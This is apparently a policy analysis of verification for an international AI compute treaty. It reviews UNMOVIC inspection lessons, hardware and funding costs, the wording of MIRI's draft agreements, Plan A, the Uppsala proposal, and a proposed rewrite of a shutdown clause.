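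UNMOVIC planned to test chemical and biological samples quickly on site, then again in its Baghdad laboratory, and to have at least two certified laboratories outside Iraq confirm the results. Where possible, inspectors would split each sample into four parts. Two would go to the outside laboratories and one to Iraq, and UNMOVIC would keep the last for reference. If the laboratories disagreed or Iraq disputed the result, the test could be repeated.

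The same arrangement would work well for computing records because anyone can copy them exactly. Two independent facilities could re-run the same part of the training, while the operator and the inspectorate each kept a sealed copy of the records.

Old samples can also become more informative. In 1991 laboratories could not properly analyse biological samples that contained disinfectants. With better methods, the same samples later tested positive for the anthrax strain that Iraq had used in its weapons programme. UNMOVIC recommends keeping samples for 15 years. A long archive of computing records would help inspectors in the same way. It would also give a thief more to steal, and better tools would make the stolen records easier to exploit, so both sides should have to be present to open the archive.

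UNSCOM and UNMOVIC kept poor archives. People expected UNSCOM to last about a year, so nobody planned a proper registry. Over time, staff lost or misplaced some documents, and others were stolen. Photographs got worse after UNSCOM stopped sending a professional photographer, and many had no labels. Inspectors also demanded far more data from Iraq than they used. A second translator often read a document differently from the first, and the same could happen with Chinese engineering records.

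This is UNMOVIC's own account of its reforms, and it had less than four months of inspections to try them. The evidence of what went wrong at UNSCOM is much stronger than the evidence that UNMOVIC's reforms would have lasted.

### The equipment and who pays for it

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the Kokotajlo interview, estimates that the initial verification hardware for a deal between the United States and China would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. It gives no calculation, but a rough check shows that the two estimates are consistent. At $31,000 each, 20 million chips would cost $620 billion, and their buildings, land and power connections would cost about another $290 billion at Epoch AI's average. Between 0.1% and 1% of that total is $0.9 billion to $9 billion.

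Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate for one component, the network taps that copy data for inspectors. It puts taps on a site's outside connections at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, and optical taps on its internal network at about 0.2–1.5%. For the same 20 million chips, that means less than $100 million for the outside connections and $1.8 billion to $14 billion for the internal network. The cost of internal taps alone could therefore exceed single-digit billions, even though Cankaya expects them to capture only random samples at first. Tapping copper cables would be harder and would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

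These figures exclude the secure facilities for re-running work and the specialists who would try to break the equipment. Even so, the hardware would cost far more than the inspectors, but little compared with the data centres it monitored.

An inspectorate with a large budget can still run out of cash if its members don't pay on time. In May 2026 the EU told an IAEA meeting that members had not paid €124.2 million of their regular dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, and warned of a serious liquidity risk. Under a compute treaty, the United States and China would probably contribute the most money and have the most sites to inspect. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without openly refusing an inspection.

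A charge on new chips would make this harder. If manufacturers paid $20 for each chip and sold 10 million a year, the inspectorate would receive $200 million, enough to pay its inspectors and many analysts. Governments could still order manufacturers not to pay, so the mandate should also require a reserve that covers at least a year of inspections. The parties would have to fill this reserve before the treaty took effect.

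## Draft AI agreements: what their wording would require

Authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written two full-length drafts of an AI agreement. Both would stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors write that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has the same fifteen-article structure and often the same wording, but puts different people in charge.

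The two drafts also word their bans differently. In the book's treaty, "Each Party to this Treaty shall not develop" superintelligence. In the November agreement, each party "does not develop" it, though each "shall report" its larger training runs. Lawyers would probably read both forms as duties, but a state accused of a breach could argue that the drafters changed the verb because they meant something weaker. A final text should therefore use "shall" for every duty.

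Governments have so far used much softer language about AI. The US Treasury secretary described the understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 as one that humans *should* always take part in military decisions. A statement that two governments "believe" something "should" happen expresses an opinion, so neither government can breach it.

### Thresholds, bodies and votes

Both drafts sort training runs by size:

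| Training compute | Rule | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | 42 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration, approval and monitoring | Up to 69 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | The declared 90-day run is 31 times this limit |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the amount of training compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. They call their numbers guesses that need more study.

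Under the definition, if a developer uses a less precise number format, inspectors count either the total operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so the developer can't halve its total on paper by switching formats. However, the limits apply to each "training run", and neither draft has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP would come to almost 10²⁴, and a developer could argue that none of them needed approval.

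The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). All member states sit in its conference. Its 15-seat Executive Council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and no member has a veto. The Council approves challenge inspections by majority. The treaty doesn't make clear whether that means eight of the fifteen members or a majority of those present, which could be six if only the quorum of ten attends. The phrase "present and voting" appears in another clause but not in this one, which suggests that the drafters meant eight, but they should have written the number.

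Under the November agreement, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates the checks.

Under both drafts, the director-general can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting "poses a security risk". The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The November agreement leaves unclear whether the United States or China could veto the change on its first day, since one clause gives them a general veto and another keeps the change in effect for 30 days.

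### What each state would have to do

| Duty | Evidence | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a run above 10²² FLOP | Training code and a FLOP estimate; the November agreement adds all training data | Before the run | Approval, refusal or changes |
| Halt a forbidden run that the state discovers | The state's own checks or any other source | None stated | The run may resume only with international approval |
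| Move all larger chip clusters to declared sites | A register of locations, chip types, quantities and connections | 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days | Continuous monitoring on site |
| Give notice before moving chips | The planned transfer | 14 days ahead | Inspectors may watch; under the November agreement they must also approve |
| Stop prohibited research | Interviews, job records, auditors inside organisations | None stated | "Proportionate" penalties under national law |
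| Open a suspected site | "Credible information" | 24 hours after the Council's call | No specific penalty for refusal |

The drafts differ most on who approves a declared run. Under the book's treaty, a run is approved if ISIA does not respond within 30 days, but ISIA can extend that period as often as it likes, and states can appeal only against "excessive delays". Under the November agreement, a run cannot go ahead until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, approve it in writing, and they have no deadline. Either inspector could block a competitor's medical model indefinitely without giving a reason.

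The technical body can pause a run that has already started, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Neither draft specifies what test or score would meet that standard, or who would make the judgment, and neither sets a deadline for reviewing a pause. Under the November agreement, the United States and China could veto a pause that affected their own companies, while every other state would have to comply.

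### Chips in declared buildings

Both drafts require states to put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely.

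Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. That is a good reason for new models, but at the same speed, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit for further training of an existing model in 73 days. Someone could therefore exceed that limit on an unmonitored cluster.

The 120-day deadline leaves a larger gap. The ban on training applies from the first day, but a state could wait four months before declaring its clusters. In that time the example cluster could perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 41 times the limit. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days. They worry that stages would give states more time to hide chips. For a compute limit, the staged version still seems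 better, because the biggest sites can exceed the limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

Small clusters will be hard to find under any schedule. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing the duty to declare clusters of 17 chips would therefore depend mostly on each state's own police and sales records.

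The drafts also leave many details to technical annexes that nobody has written. The November agreement has seven bracketed notes for such details, which include the definition of an AI chip, how inspectors monitor a declared run, how to destroy old chips and which factories to watch. Its drafters point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left inspection details to later agreements between the IAEA and each state. But a state that has already joined can bargain over an annex for years, so the parties should finish at least the chip definition and the monitoring rules before ratification.

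### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. They conclude that a limit on compute alone would soon fail, so both drafts also restrict research.

The book's treaty restricts any improvement in training methods that would raise "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Read literally, that covers a student who makes a chatbot run slightly faster. The November agreement restricts only methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed, and it permits work on specific applications such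 as drug discovery. This version would cover far fewer people, but people would have more trouble knowing whether it covered them, because it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "dramatically".

Each state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. International staff (or American and Chinese officials, under the November agreement) could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also monitor where researchers work and, under the book's treaty, track their "whereabouts". Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge.

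A compute inspectorate would be badly suited to monitoring algorithm research. Its staff would know how to count chips and check logs, but a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper. Such research does make a compute limit less effective, but governments could respond with a separate agreement or by lowering the limit regularly.

### Suspected sites and the use of force

Any state could ask the Council for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the Council would have no deadline for its decision. Once the Council called for an inspection, the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other states' officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which closes a gap in the chemical rules that lets people leave unsearched. The example cluster could still perform 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in those 24 hours, about a third of the limit. If the accuser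 first asked for clarification, as the dispute article allows, the accused state would have another five days to answer, and the cluster would have passed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before inspectors entered.

Two further clauses help a state that wants to delay inspections. The inspected state has to approve the members of the team, and neither draft covers what happens if it rejects them all. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and a state with hundreds of data centres could use up that limit by provoking false alarms.

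The voting rule matters more than either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the November agreement, it goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree, so an inspection of a secret Chinese site would need China's consent. The book's treaty has no such veto.

If the Council finds a violation, it "can" demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include military strikes on data centres and sabotage by cyberattack. Under both drafts, any party may take them without the Council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the rules or "imminently intends" to. The drafts describe force as a last resort and require it to be proportionate, and the Council reviews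 each action only afterwards.

Under the November agreement, the United States would need China's consent to send inspectors into a suspected Chinese data centre, but it could bomb the building based on its own assessment of the evidence. Inspection should be easier than attack, so that a worried government has something to try before using force.

The legal basis is also weak. Both drafts invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model would hardly qualify as an armed attack. Members could agree not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined.

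The book's treaty requires Protective Actions to stop once "AIAI" has verified that the threat is over, but it never establishes a body with that name. This is presumably a drafting error for ISIA. If the treaty were in force, the error would affect the clause that ends a military operation. The November agreement corrects it.

A state may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable all its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This goes well beyond the older exit clauses. A state would gain much less from a withdrawal like North Korea's, but governments would also be much more reluctant to join.

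### Plan A: shared access, national regulators

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others are doing.

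Under Plan A, the two governments would tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers. The governments would also find the existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

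Most of the duties fall on companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists them: chip factories, buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they ran. These duties are concrete enough that a drafter could turn them into treaty articles without much trouble.

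The plan is much vaguer on how governments would settle disagreements. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way to decide the rules, with each side letting the other see all its AI research. But two governments can look at the same experiment and disagree about whether it is dangerous. In one episode of the scenario, states prohibit a training practice once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. An agreement with that wording would need to specify who calculates the clout.

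The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it has detailed monitoring rules and a final sanction, but no intermediate procedure such as the World Trade Organization's for trade disputes. Under the sanction, called mutually assured compute destruction, each side can disable the other's AI chips but loses its own. It would rely on remote kill switches, or on placing data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The critique adds that experts would disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous, whereas a missile launch is a clear signal. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also gain from triggering the destruction.

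A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author argued that even without one, openness and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a government deciding whether to let a rival switch off its data centres will want to know what else the rival would have to try first.

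Supporters call the deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat unnoticed. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the first chip declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. He is right that the label is wrong, because good equipment reduces what states must take on trust but someone still has to decide what a suspicious reading means.

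### The Uppsala proposal: inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with three layers of checks. The first is a global monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and readings that operators volunteer. The second is site visits, made routinely at the largest sites or in response to an anomaly or a state's request. The third is a challenge inspection that would start automatically when the computing data look abnormal.

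This would avoid the veto in the November agreement, but the proposal leaves open how to calibrate the triggers. If the organisation tested 300 sites once a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would start about 110 inspections a year at innocent sites. If half of the sites were in one country, that country would use up the 20 inspections allowed by the institute's drafts in under five months.

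An automatic trigger should therefore start with a milder step than inspection, such as a demand for records, and lead to an inspection only if the records don't explain the anomaly. The trigger can't be based on the volunteered readings, because an operator with something to hide won't volunteer them.

| | Who checks | What starts a visit to a suspected site | Who decides that a state is in breach | Limit on training |
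|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book's treaty | A new agency | A majority of a 15-seat council | The same council | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| November agreement | Mainly the United States and China | Consent of both | Both together | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Plan A | National regulators and foreign auditors | Standing access to licensed sites | Governments, by bargaining | A rising ceiling on capabilities |
| Uppsala proposal | A new organisation | An anomaly or a state's request | Left open | Left open |

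### Objections and replies

Critics of Plan A called it a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines in much the same way. Ordinary devices would stay outside the rules, because a single H100 costs about $40,000 and a secret project would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. In January 2026, the US government also introduced rules requiring chip makers to check their customers and have a laboratory test their chips. The reply is convincing for chips, but Astral Codex Ten concedes a loss of freedom elsewhere, since Plan A would stop companies from training new models that anyone can download and run.

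The reply doesn't work for the institute's drafts, which would monitor researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues defend the drafts by arguing that the present race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if that is true, it is a reason for an agreement but not for tracking individuals. A mandate limited to chips and data centres would avoid most of this objection.

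**Loss of sovereignty.** Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that states might see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. The November agreement gives smaller states further reasons for concern, because the United States and China could amend it for everyone by agreeing between themselves. If France joined, a French laboratory that wanted to train a model on the example cluster for an hour would need written permission from an American and a Chinese official. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can act quickly and that its membership reflects who has power over AI. They also offer states an incentive to join, since only members could own large clusters or buy chips freely. Under the book's treaty, any member can block an amendment, which protects smaller states better but makes the text very hard to change.

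Taiwan makes the problem harder because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a given model. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to drop to 3.7 × 10²² after three years to keep blocking the same models. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower figure in 27 days, compared with two years for the original limit. To address this, the drafts include research limits, regular tests of new models and an emergency power for the director-general. But under the November agreement, a lower threshold lapses after 30 days if either the United States or China objects. It would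 be safer to write a yearly reduction into the text and require a vote to stop it. Plan A's supporters accept that technology will eventually make any such deal ineffective, and want to use the time it provides within a decade or two.

**Great-power vetoes.** Scher and colleagues defend the two vetoes as politically realistic. Neither government is likely to accept a body that could outvote it, and each would also run its own checks with all the information that the technical body collects. This is a good argument for a veto over amendments and budgets but a poor one for a veto over inspections, because a party that can block an inspection gives its rival little reason to rely on the agreement. The two governments could keep their vetoes on policy but let an inspection go ahead unless both vote against it.

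### One clause, rewritten

Under the November agreement, operators must switch off their AI hardware if the technical body decides that "current verification methods cannot provide sufficient assurance" against prohibited use. This could shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars, and the text gives no measure of "sufficient". A more precise version could read:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
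| Object | This article applies to every declared cluster. "Unexplained computing" means the chip-hours in any 90 days during which chips were switched on without a record that passes the checks in Annex X, multiplied by the lowest and the highest speed found for that type of chip in the latest joint calibration. |
| Trigger | If the higher estimate exceeds 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the technical body shall notify the operator and its state within 6 hours. |
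| Deadline | On receiving the notice, the operator shall stop all training at the cluster and preserve its data. It shall supply any missing records within 24 hours. The technical body shall publish its result to all parties within a further 48 hours. |
| Standard of evidence | The technical body shall count computing as explained only if the records pass the checks in Annex X. It need not show that a forbidden run took place. |
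| Error margin | If the lower estimate still exceeds 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the result is "excess". If only the higher one does, the result is "unverified". Otherwise the case is closed. |
| Consequence | After an "excess", the operator shall switch off the cluster for 30 days and let inspectors search its storage in a secure facility. After an "unverified" result, it may resume training with an inspector on site for 90 days. A second "excess" within a year doubles the shutdown. No party may veto a result, and neither result is a finding that the state trained a forbidden model. |

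The limit is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of the 10²⁴ threshold, because a cheat could stay under the threshold at each site by splitting a run between two. Suppose joint calibration has found that the chips in the example cluster run at between 35% and 42% of peak speed. If the cluster's logging system fails for 30 hours, the higher estimate is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit, so nothing happens. After 36 hours without logs the result is "unverified", and after 48 hours it is "excess", unless the operator can recover the records. Ordinary repairs would not trigger the clause. Five failed chips a day, each running unrecorded for 24 hours, would use only about 3% of the allowance.

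The clause would be much harder to meet at the largest sites. A cluster with 200,000 such chips would reach the limit if its logs were missing for about 100 minutes in 90 days, so its operator would need a second, independent recording system. The parties would also have to write Annex X first, and its checks depend on unfinished methods for re-running past work. Until those methods are ready, inspectors could apply the clause only to sites where slow links between groups of chips rule out large training runs. They would use the state of those links as evidence in place of the missing records.
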